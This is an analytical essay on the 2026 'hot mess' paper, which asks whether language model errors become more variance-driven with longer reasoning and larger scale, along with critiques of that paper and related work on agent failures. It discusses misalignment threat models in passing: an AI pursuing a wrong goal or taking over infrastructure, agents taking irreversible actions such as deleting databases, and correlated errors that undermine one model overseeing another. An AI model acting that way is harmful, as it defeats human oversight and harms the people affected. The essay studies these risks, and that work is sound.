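In this example, the model departs from its usual result more often when its reasoning is long. Its average accuracy stays the same because it misses some questions it normally gets right and correctly answers about as many that it normally misses.

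Longer reasoning may accompany less predictable answers without causing them. If a model happens to generate an attractive alternative halfway through a problem, it will probably write more while comparing the two options, and it will also be more likely to reach an unusual answer. In that case, the alternative causes both the length and the inconsistency, and cutting the reasoning short wouldn't make the answer more reliable.

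One critic of the paper argued that the pattern could come from the questions rather than the model. On many questions, a short, plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a longer argument can support any of them. For example, if one familiar formula leads to option B of a physics problem in two lines, and the other options require longer derivations, some correct and some not, short runs will nearly all answer B and long runs will vary in their answers. Any system that reasons in steps would show the same pattern, so the critic concluded that the experiment can't support a claim about language models in particular.

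The critic is right that the experiment doesn't identify a cause. An engineer who sees that an agent took unusually long over a task still has good reason to try again and compare the results. But the experiment gives weaker support to the forecast that future systems will fail more erratically because they will work for longer, since that forecast depends on length itself, or something that always comes with it, producing the inconsistency.

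The two halves may also differ in ways that the researchers didn't control. On GPQA, some of the ten sets of sample questions may have prompted longer reasoning than others, in which case the long and short runs came from somewhat different prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SWE-bench runs all started from the same prompt and showed the same effect. But the SWE-bench runs that reached the message limit would mostly fall in the longer half.

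### Making a model think for longer

Testing whether length causes inconsistency requires changing the length, which the 2026 paper does in one experiment. The experiment varies the reasoning budget, a setting that lets customers choose how much a model reasons. The OpenAI models offer low, medium and high settings, and the researchers gave Sonnet 4 budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If thinking for longer made errors less consistent, we would expect error-incoherence to rise instead. Hägele and colleagues report that the effect of budget was much smaller than the effect of natural variation in length between runs of the same question.

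The two results are compatible. A student who spends far longer than usual on one exam question is probably unsure of the answer, but giving the whole class an extra half hour gives students time to check their work without making them less sure.

With pass/fail scoring, higher accuracy raises error-incoherence unless the remaining failures become more concentrated on particular questions. Since error-incoherence fell as accuracy rose, larger budgets probably removed many of the occasional mistakes and left the questions that the models always get wrong. Checking one's work would have this effect, because it catches slips but can't supply missing knowledge.

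The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, however, because a higher budget setting may change how a model reasons as well as how much, and the companies haven't published how the budgets work. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting errors. They looked for signs of this in the Qwen3 models by counting how often "Wait" appeared in the reasoning, relative to its length. On GPQA they found no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were less consistent on questions where "Wait" appeared more often, which might mean that the models were being overcautious. Neither result supports the idea that visible backtracking makes errors more consistent.

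Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, lengthened the reasoning more forcefully. By Hägele and colleagues' account, the team inserted "Wait" into the model's text to keep it going, and attributed the resulting failures to greater variance in the output. This is the best evidence that extra length can cause inconsistency, since the experimenters created the length themselves. But "Wait" also implies that something is wrong with the preceding text, so the failures may reflect that hint as much as the added length. Hägele and colleagues also point out that the result may not resemble natural overthinking. The study didn't divide its errors into bias and variance, so it can't show whether variance's share of the error rose.

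Longer reasoning could just as well make a model wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a question about the price of a train ticket mentions a discount that doesn't apply. In short runs, the model correctly ignores the discount. In longer runs, its reasoning leads it to apply the discount every time, so it always gives the same wrong price. Its error rises from zero to the maximum, and its error-incoherence is 0.

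Some research has found that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. One example is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) by Gema and colleagues, who include four of the 2026 paper's five authors. According to Hägele and colleagues, this research doesn't distinguish systematic errors from inconsistent ones. Lower accuracy is therefore compatible with both the train-ticket case and the scattered answers that Ghosal and colleagues had in mind.

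Hägele and colleagues mention one result that points towards errors in a consistent direction. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that a failed line of reasoning systematically influences the steps that come after it. Within a run, this keeps the model on the wrong track. But if each run starts with a different failed attempt, the final answers will still differ, so the influence could raise or lower error-incoherence.

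### Combining many answers

One practical advantage of inconsistent errors is that averaging removes them. Hägele and colleagues demonstrated this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, each expressed as probabilities for the options, and averaged them in groups called ensembles. For each ensemble size, they compared ten ensembles with no answers in common, so the largest size they could test was 32.

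Variance fell in proportion to the size of the ensemble, written 1/*E*, and bias stayed the same. This is what statistical theory predicts for the average of independent answers, so the experiment is more of a check than a discovery. (In the KL version of the measure, bias also fell slightly, because of the small number that the researchers used in place of zero probabilities.)

Since bias stays the same, the effect on error-incoherence is easy to calculate. If a single answer has an error-incoherence of *r*, an ensemble of *E* answers has:

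*r* / (*r* + *E*(1 − *r*))

If error-incoherence starts at 0.5, an ensemble of 8 lowers it to 0.11 and an ensemble of 32 lowers it to 0.03. But even with 32 answers, total error falls by only 48%, because averaging doesn't reduce the half that came from bias. The ensemble is wrong less often than a single run, but when it is wrong, it is nearly always wrong in the same way. Lower error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a system is safer in every respect. If a company combined many runs to prevent accidents, averaging would not remove any wrong goal the runs shared.

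Averaging is also much harder for agents than for exam questions because, as Hägele and colleagues note, actions in the real world often can't be undone. If an agent deletes a database, for example, running it again to average out the error won't restore the data. A company could sometimes avoid this problem by having several agents work on copies of its customer records and comparing the results before changing the originals. That wouldn't help with an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

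### Newer models

All of these results come from models that were more than a year old by October 2026, and no one appears to have published a replication of the length experiments on 2026 models. Newer models can work for much longer without help, so the old results cover only the shorter tasks that agents now do.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with one another. If a model gives a 50% chance of rain, an 80% chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains and a 20% chance if it stays dry, then it should give a 50% overall chance of cancellation. If it gives 70% instead, its probabilities are inconsistent by 20 percentage points.

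Reasoning length didn't predict the size of these contradictions. The two models with the smallest contradictions reasoned the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Within each model, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the contradiction ranged from −0.22 to 0.25 across 130 cases, and for most models it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also compared different wordings of the same question, much as the 2026 paper compared long and short runs. A model's judgements were no more or less compatible under the wording that led it to reason longer.

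This counts against a broader claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent in general. It is compatible with the finding about error-incoherence, because a model can give a different answer in every run even if its judgements within each run are consistent with each other.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) examines what goes wrong when agents take on longer tasks, using more than 3,100 runs by several families of models. As the tasks got longer, the agents failed more often, and faulty planning and forgotten information became the main problems. Early mistakes in the plan carried over into later actions, and agents lost track of constraints as their context grew.

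The study supports the idea that long tasks bring their own kinds of failure, but it doesn't show whether those failures are consistent, because it sorts them by type and doesn't divide them into bias and variance. For example, an agent would count as forgetting whether it forgot the same instruction in every run, and so did the same damage each time, or forgot a different instruction in each run, and so did different damage.

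## Whether more capable models fail more consistently

The hot mess hypothesis was originally that smarter systems should behave less coherently, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the effect of length. Among the language models that Hägele and colleagues compared by size, larger ones generally failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models failed about as consistently as smaller ones, or slightly less so. The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from a survey of opinions and a toy experiment, neither of which measured what happens when a language model repeats a task.

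### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who had a PhD or were working towards one, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which came to 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence, so the 15 subjects in the 2026 paper's account are really 14 people.)

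The intelligence question was "How intelligent is this entity?" The instructions told raters to judge capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. The coherence question came in three phrasings, which were meant to make it less ambiguous:

- how well one could explain the entity's behavior as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
- how closely the behavior matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
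- how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess"

Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis. He gave each rater the entities in random order and asked about only one of the two properties, so that nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other.

Within each category (living creatures, organizations and machine learning models), entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. The raters also judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Comparisons between categories are hard to interpret, though. At least one rater ranked every organization above every individual human because organizations are made of humans.

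Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results "suggestive rather than definitive". The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly. The trend was still larger than the error bars, but he acknowledged that the disagreement raises doubts about what the coherence question measured.

The wording could be read in different ways. A commenter on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that the first two phrasings suggest something that has one well-defined goal, which is why a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google. The "hot mess" phrasing instead suggests self-sabotage, as when a person repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. A large company could run hundreds of unrelated projects that don't sabotage each other, so a rater could reasonably put it near the top or near the bottom.

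If raters were thinking of a single simple goal, the negative trend is unsurprising, because more capable entities can do more kinds of things. A sea anemone does so little that one goal can explain most of its behavior. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related possibility: crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people may understand less of what crows do.

The way the lists were made could also have produced some of the trend, as one reader pointed out about the organizations. Suppose an organization can become well known by having very able people or by sticking to one aim for decades. Organizations with neither advantage stay obscure and don't get listed. Listed organizations with less able people will mostly be there because of their focus, so ability and focus will seem opposed even if they are unrelated among organizations in general. The same problem could affect the well-known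 people and machine learning models, but it is a less convincing explanation for the animals.

Other readers thought the sample was too small and the judgments of coherence probably inaccurate. They also doubted that a trend among ants, companies and the machine learning models of early 2023 would continue in much more intelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that it might not, since a sufficiently intelligent system could examine its own behavior and make itself more coherent. He suggested treating it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, because the more frightening kind of misalignment would then become more plausible.

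Even if the trend is real, smarter entities could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of it that the entity applies coherently. An entity with 10 units of capability that applies 60% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 6, while one with 100 units that applies only 20% coherently would have 20. AI companies train their models to be effective, but the raters were instructed to ignore effectiveness.

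He also proposed replacing opinions with measurements. For an animal or a company, researchers could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or staff time, goes to activities that don't serve its survival or its mission. For a machine learning model, they could check how much its performance varies with small changes to the task or the random seed. The 2026 paper measured something close to this second idea.

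The paper nevertheless presents the survey alongside its experiments. To put the results on the same scale, Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence rankings and labeled them "error-incoherence". But the raters weren't asked about errors or repeated attempts, so their rankings don't measure variance as a share of error. RobertM called it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. That is harsh, since Sohl-Dickstein had openly described the survey's limits, but the survey can't confirm the experiments' results because it measures something different.

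### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The most relevant evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family. Hägele and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence, but models in the same family have similar designs, so they differ in fewer other ways. The main comparison uses Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

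The researchers sorted the MMLU general-knowledge questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them and split them into equal-sized groups. They then calculated the bias and variance of every Qwen3 model on each group. The models were wrong more often on questions with longer reasoning, so the groups run roughly from easy to hard.

Larger models were more accurate in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions as the models got larger. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but much more slowly on the hard ones, where it fell more slowly than bias. Some invented numbers show how this changes the ratio:

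| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, small model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Easy questions, large model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Hard questions, small model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hard questions, large model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The large model has less bias and less variance than the small one on both sets of questions. Its error-incoherence is higher on the hard questions only because its bias is reduced by a larger proportion than its variance.

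In the real results, the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. The paper describes it as rising in one place and as constant or rising in another. Hägele and colleagues report the same general pattern on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma3 and Meta's Llama3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise for the families they tested. Gemma3 and Llama3 are less suited to the experiment because they are not reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to reason step by step. On GPQA, the researchers also had to leave out the sample questions, because the models copied their format, which gave answers without reasoning.

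Both families sometimes gave answers that the software couldn't read, which the researchers replaced with equal probabilities for all the options. If a small model's answers to a question are unreadable in every run, its error on that question is pure bias, but if only some are unreadable, the switching adds variance. Error-incoherence could therefore change with size partly because larger models are better at following the required format.

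Wrong answer keys could explain part of the improvement on easy questions, just as they could explain part of the length trend. They add about the same amount of bias whatever the model's size, so that bias makes up more of the total error as models get larger and real mistakes become rare. A larger model can then seem to fail more consistently even if its real mistakes are just as inconsistent as a small model's.

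On hard questions, the ratio may rise because the model has improved. If a small model always gets a question wrong and a larger one sometimes gets it right, the larger model's error on that question is less consistent. On pass/fail tasks, the success rate also caps the ratio, so a model that completes 20% of a set of hard tasks can't have a ratio above 0.2, while one that completes 60% can reach 0.6.

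The researchers used the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning to group questions by difficulty, which may have exaggerated the difference between easy and hard questions. A question that was unusually confusing for that model would end up in the hardest group, even if it gave smaller models no special trouble, and an unusually clear one would end up in the easiest. This would make the largest model look less consistent on hard questions and more consistent on easy ones, which is the reported pattern. The effect may be small, since Qwen3 models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions. Using a model from another family to form the groups would have avoided the problem.

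Model size was also a much weaker predictor of error-incoherence than reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3 models didn't reason for significantly longer or shorter than the others, so differences in length can't be masking a strong effect of size.

The commercial models don't show a clear relationship either. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, noted that Claude Sonnet 4's errors were more consistent than those of o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. On one set of safety questions, Claude Opus 4 was less consistent than Sonnet 4. These models differ in much more than size, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

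Another reason to be cautious about a trend among small models is that it can reverse among larger ones. According to Hägele and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that variance can increase with model size before it eventually declines. That work concerned variance in the textbook sense, between separately trained models, so it doesn't predict how repeated runs of one model will vary.

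### Training a model to walk downhill

The 2026 paper's toy experiment asks what a model learns first: which goal to aim for, or how to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest value of a function. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose a function with a single lowest point, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b). You can picture it as a valley, although it has four dimensions. The position is x, the bottom is b, and the matrix A sets how steeply the valley rises in each direction. It curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend.
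2. A hand-written program started from random points around the bottom and repeatedly took a step of length 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.
3. The researchers wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.
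4. They placed each trained model at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own. After each step, the software worked out the new position and gave it to the model.

Bias measured how far the average final position was from the bottom of the valley, and variance measured how widely the final positions scattered around their average. For every model, variance's share of the error grew with the number of steps. The smaller models eventually lost the path and stalled, which limited their variance. Larger models followed the correct path for longer, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

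Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep to a long sequence of steps. If the same were true of advanced AI, it would fail more often by making mistakes in pursuit of the right goal than by competently pursuing a wrong one.

But the variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. Each model always output its most probable token, so two runs from the same starting point would have followed the same path. Its variance would therefore have been zero under the definition used for the language models.

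For a simpler example, imagine a one-dimensional valley with its bottom at 0 and a model that always stops one unit short of the bottom. It ends at −1 when it starts from the left and at 1 when it starts from the right. The average is 0, so bias is zero and error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the model makes the same mistake every time, so we can predict where it will stop from the side it starts on.

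The bias figure is more informative, because a model that headed for the same wrong point from every start would have a large bias. The sharp fall in bias is therefore reasonable evidence that the larger models were, on average, heading for the correct point.

The design also makes high error-incoherence likely for a very good model. Because the hand-written program always takes steps of the same length, it keeps stepping over the bottom of the valley instead of settling there. Its final positions are scattered around the bottom, and their average is very close to it. A perfect copy of the program would therefore have almost no bias and a little variance, so its error-incoherence would be close to 1. This follows from the set-up and isn't a result in the paper. But the paper's illustration shows the largest models following the program's path almost perfectly, so some of the rise in error-incoherence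 with size may just reflect more accurate copying.

RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from stalling when they couldn't follow the path, not from heading for a different destination. On this view, the fall in bias shows only that larger models are better at the task, and it provides "approximately no evidence" about misaligned superintelligence.

Johnston replied that RobertM hadn't addressed the main result, that bias fell faster than variance. He wasn't sure whether the experiment was a good test of which comes first, the right target or a powerful general ability to reach targets. But he thought it was at least some evidence that the right target comes first, though how strong was an open question.

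The valley experiment is probably quite a weak test of whether models learn the wrong goal, because every path in the training data led towards the same point, so there was no plausible wrong goal to pick up. Johnston himself mentioned a better example, a game-playing agent that learned to travel to the right instead of going after a coin. An agent can easily learn this if the coin is always on the right during training, because both goals then lead to the same behavior. A stronger version of the valley experiment would train models on paths that fit two possible destinations, then separate the destinations and see which one the larger models chose.

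### The dispute over how the paper reported scale

According to the paper's abstract, the effect of scale depends on the experiment, and "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". RobertM calls this selective emphasis and argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. The main exceptions RobertM accepts are the toy experiment and Gemma3, though Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

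RobertM calls the abstract's claim "technically true" in the post's summary and "basically false" later. The first description is fairer, since the paper contains several such settings. RobertM also overstated the opposite case at first, writing that consistency had increased with size in almost every experiment. After Johnston objected, RobertM agreed that this was sloppy and corrected it.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He pointed to the paper's summary chart, where error-incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings and the third is mixed. But those two are the survey and the toy experiment. The mixed setting is the only one in which the researchers gave language models the same questions repeatedly, so it should count for more than the other two combined in predicting how language models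 will fail.

His summary is more cautious than the chart. He concludes that making models more intelligent doesn't consistently reduce the incoherence of their errors on fixed tasks, and the data support that. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues also reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. The paper's wording is less careful. One heading describes larger and more intelligent systems as "sometimes" more incoherent, while the text below it uses "often".

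Sohl-Dickstein combines the mixed result for scale with the stronger one for length. He expects smarter models to make less consistent errors because they will take on more complex tasks. This would follow if length itself causes inconsistency, but the experiments haven't established that. If difficulty is the cause, the prediction holds only if tasks get harder faster than models improve. A model that can reliably do a day's work may fail more consistently on one-hour tasks than today's models do. On one-day tasks, it may fail at least as consistently as today's models do on one-hour tasks.

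Sohl-Dickstein also defends extrapolating from small experiments. The total error of AI models has often followed regular trends from toy systems up to large ones, and he expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments. That is a good reason to measure these trends. But error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on hard ones, so a forecaster first has to decide whether a future system's work will be more like the easy questions or the hard ones. The answer will change over time, since questions that are hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next.

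One commenter on RobertM's post found the premise ridiculous because AI companies are working so hard to make their models stay coherent for longer. Sohl-Dickstein's reply to RobertM partly answers this objection. He argued that the companies are trying to reduce the total error but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

A model's error-incoherence across a whole test could fall because of its training method, with no change in its size. Hägele and colleagues mention work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on a form of self-improvement that concentrates a model's probability on its higher-quality responses, which essentially reduces variance. If a model gives the right answer in 70% of runs, this training might raise the figure to 95%. On a question where the model rates a wrong answer highest, the same training could make it give that answer nearly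 every time.

### Consistent preferences and shared mistakes

*Utility Engineering* (2025) seems to point in the opposite direction from the survey. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and reported that larger models had more consistent preferences. For example, a model with consistent preferences that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The more consistent a model's choices are, the better a single utility function can describe them.

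The 2023 survey asked about almost the same property, and its six raters thought smarter machine learning models had less of it. Measured choices are better evidence than those raters' impressions. However, forcing a model to choose between two outcomes can produce a preference where the model had no settled one. The model's choices may also depend on the outcomes' wording or order, and it may choose differently when it has tools and a task.

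An agent with consistent preferences can still fail inconsistently. An agent moving customer records might say every time that it prefers a complete database to an early finish, and an early finish to tidy file names. It could still lose different records on each attempt because it forgets what it has renamed. *Utility Engineering* therefore doesn't contradict the finding that error-incoherence rises on some hard questions, but it makes it harder to claim that larger models are less coherent in general.

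Other research compares the mistakes of different models. According to Hägele and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that this similarity causes problems when one model evaluates another.

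Different models' errors can become more alike even as each model's own errors become less consistent. Suppose a question has four options, one of them wrong but tempting. Two models each choose the right answer in half of their runs and the tempting one in the other half. Each has an error-incoherence of 0.5 in the Brier version of the measure, yet whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

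Suppose a company uses one of these models to check the other and accepts an answer only when the two agree. Half of the wrong answers will pass this check. If each model's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only one in six would pass.

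## Why errors might scatter or accumulate over a long run

Hägele and colleagues did not test why errors become less consistent over longer runs. They suggest that language models do not naturally pursue goals and that small random errors add up, but neither suggestion can explain the result alone. Other researchers who have studied how agents fail on long tasks offer more specific explanations, though none of them divided the errors into bias and variance.

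### How rare are systems that pursue a goal?

A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines what comes next, exactly or with some randomness. A pendulum is one, and so is a language model, because the text so far sets the probabilities for the next token. Hägele and colleagues point out that optimisers, which steadily push some fixed quantity towards its lowest value, have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. They add that a more capable model has more possible states and actions, which makes it harder to turn into an optimiser. They conclude that nobody should expect an AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort to make it one.

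RobertM, the paper's main critic on LessWrong, thought little of this argument and left the rebuttal to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude argued that systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. If rarity were a reason to expect failure, language models shouldn't be able to write sentences. Developers use training to search for useful behavior rather than picking systems at random.

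Sohl-Dickstein replied that the rebuttal was correct "and is the point", because almost every interesting property is rare and developers have to work hard to get any of them. RobertM had also linked to an article as a reason to think that optimisation might be easier to train than other properties. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the article didn't address whether models become optimisers before they settle on the right goal. A model trained to make no errors would have to do both.

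This exchange greatly weakens the argument from rarity. Steady pursuit of the right goal is just as rare as steady pursuit of a wrong one, so we can't use rarity to predict which kind of failure to expect. The argument also applies only to perfect optimisers. Approximate ones may not be rare, just as a dart has a reasonable chance of landing within a centimetre of the line, and an AI that pursued a goal only approximately could still take over a power grid.

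### When small errors add up

The other suggestion is that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. That is usually true, but error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it rises only if variance grows proportionally faster than bias².

A toy model, which is not from the paper, shows when this happens. Imagine a walker who is supposed to stay on a mark. At each step, a constant push moves the walker a distance *b* to the right, and a random nudge of typical size *σ* moves the walker either way. The push represents a systematic error, and the nudges represent unrelated slips. After *T* steps:

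- The average position is *Tb*, so bias² is *T*²*b*².
- The variances of independent nudges add up, so variance is *Tσ*².
- Error-incoherence is *σ*² / (*σ*² + *Tb*²).

With *b* = 0.1 and *σ* = 1, the results are:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The push is a tenth the size of a typical nudge, but after 1,000 steps it accounts for most of the error, because it always goes the same way while the nudges partly cancel out. In this model, longer runs make errors more consistent, which is the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found.

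Accumulation does produce the reported rise in error-incoherence if the systematic error stops growing. Suppose every run misreads the task and starts 10 units off target, with no systematic error added after that. Bias² stays at 100 while variance grows, so error-incoherence rises from 0.01 after one step to 0.91 after 1,000. But the GPQA results don't quite fit this version either, because bias also grew with reasoning length, though more slowly than variance.

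Now suppose that each run has a constant push of 0.1 per step, with the direction, left or right, set at random at the start. The average position is still the mark, so bias is 0 and error-incoherence is 1 at every length. After 1,000 steps, variance is 11,000, of which 10,000 comes from the pushes. Each run drifts in one direction, like an agent that settles on a different wrong goal each time, but error-incoherence is the same as for a walker with no push.

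The variance of a walker's position grows in proportion to the walking time, *T*, if the walker wanders aimlessly, but in proportion to *T*² if it picks a random direction and keeps to it. Researchers could look for this difference in tasks where an agent can drift ever further from the target, but not in multiple-choice questions, where an answer can't become more and more wrong.

So accumulation alone can't explain why variance makes up a growing share of the error. A growing share also doesn't mean that the individual runs lacked a goal.

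### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the toy model, the walker's nudges don't depend on earlier ones. Language models may be different because a model's earlier mistakes become part of the input for the text it produces next.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model receives a word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

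All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

We would expect success rates to fall somewhat as tasks get longer, even if accuracy per step stayed the same. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *T* steps with probability *p*ᵀ. A model that is 99% accurate per step would complete 69 steps about half the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate would complete 693.

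However, the models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to predict likely text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

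Larger models handled long text better, but not the errors in it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, yet they still became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes to it.

On this task, the problem went away when the researchers let the Qwen3 models think before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to try to succeed at the task instead of producing likely text. The models also couldn't see their thinking from previous turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh.

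Many agents now use reasoning models, so this simple form of self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them. But if a running total is already wrong, it stays wrong even when the model adds the next number correctly.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in other people's records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They got these rough figures by reading descriptions of the failures and counting those in which the agent seemed to repeat earlier mistakes. An agent might also repeat a mistake because the task is hard for it, without being influenced by the earlier attempt.

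Self-conditioning could explain why runs of the same task drift apart. A run that goes wrong early makes more mistakes later, while a run that happens to avoid early mistakes stays accurate, so small early differences grow. But if something near the start of a task causes every run to make the same mistake, self-conditioning could make them all worse in the same way.

### A constant chance of failing

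METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next minute of a task. Minutes are measured in human working time, however fast the agent is. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as radioactivity does over time. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

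The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through one stretch of work has a 51% chance of getting through three of the same length (0.8³ = 0.512).

Ord thought the model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

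Even accidental failures like these can't produce high error-incoherence on long tasks when scoring is pass/fail, because the ratio can't exceed the success rate. It could be at most 0.5 at the 50% horizon and 0.25 at twice that length.

The measured gap between the two horizons was larger than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, a ratio of about four. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR study that Ord used, gives a range of four to six across models. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 on one version of its task suite were further apart, at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. Given the same 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, so Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than that rate predicts.

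One explanation is that the hazard rate falls during a task, so an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible model to METR's data. Hamilton's model has a parameter *k*, which is 1 for a constant hazard rate and less than 1 for a falling one. Most AI estimates of *k* were around 0.6, and the human estimate was about 0.37.

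A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 6.6 between the horizons. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would require a *k* just under 0.5. Ord had expected an unusually low *k* for this model, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AIs. This puzzled Ord, who thought noise in the data might be responsible.

The other explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard rate:

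| | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easier kind | 90% | 81% |
| Harder kind | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 41% |

The hazard rate didn't change for either kind of task. The averages alone would still suggest that agents became much safer in the second hour, because a single constant hazard rate for all tasks predicts 25% instead of 41%.

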